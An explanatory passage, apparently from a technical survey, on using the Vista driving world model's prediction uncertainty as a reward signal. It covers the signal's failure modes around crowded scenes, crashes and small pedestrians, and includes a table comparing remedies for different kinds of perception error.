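Drive-WM scored generated videos with detectors trained on nuScenes. In *Vista*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue that such detectors may become a bottleneck in unfamiliar places, and use the video model itself for scoring instead. The model was trained on 1,740 hours of driving video from around the world. Given a few frames and a proposed action, it generates the video that should follow.

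One method scores an action by how certain the model is about its outcome. The model predicts the outcome several times from different random starting points, and the action scores well if the predictions agree. The idea is that the training videos mostly show competent driving, so the model should be more confident about what follows a sensible action than a strange one. The method needs no class list, labels for dangerous frames, or formula for distance or speed.

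The predictions can also spread out for other reasons. At a busy junction, several futures are plausible even if the car does everything right, so good driving there can score lower than careless driving on an empty road. Comparing only actions in the same scene removes part of this problem, but the reward can still penalise a sudden swerve to avoid a child, which is rare in ordinary videos, and favour following too closely, which is common. It can also favour a car speeding towards a stationary lorry, because a crash is the only likely future.

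In the comparison by Çakar and colleagues on YouTube videos, Vista's scores hardly separated crashes from expert driving.

Small objects are another weakness. Gao and colleagues point out that distant and uniform regions fill most of a driving video, leaving little of it for moving objects, so they give moving regions extra weight in training. A score averaged over the whole image would need a similar adjustment, because a pedestrian 12 pixels wide and 42 tall covers less than 0.1 per cent of a Vista frame. If every generated video leaves that pedestrian out, the predictions agree and the score is high, as it is when five segmentation models all miss the same pedestrian.

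### Which remedy suits which error

The remedies differ most in how they handle errors that recur in the same kind of scene. The table compares them on four types of error. "Partly" means a remedy helps in some cases or limits the damage.

| Remedy | Random errors | Errors that recur in one kind of scene | Unfamiliar objects | Faulty reward formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's exact record | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
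| Correction for known error rates | Yes | No | No | No |
| Disagreement penalty | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Demanding threshold | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Second sensor or human ratings | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Limited optimisation | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Vision trained on consequences | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| World model's uncertainty | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |

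Random errors are the easiest to deal with and the least harmful. When a network consistently misses people in dark coats at dusk, the more promising remedies add information it lacks, from a simulator, a different sensor or a person. Averaging more of the network's outputs or adjusting their values does not add that information.

Combining remedies can cover more types of error, but some remedies interfere with each other. Training with severities can push a segmentation model's probabilities towards 0 or 1, so that changing the threshold has little effect. A disagreement penalty and a strict threshold both reduce the reward in doubtful scenes, so a car trained with both may hardly move. Engineers would need to test the combination they intend to use, not just each remedy alone.
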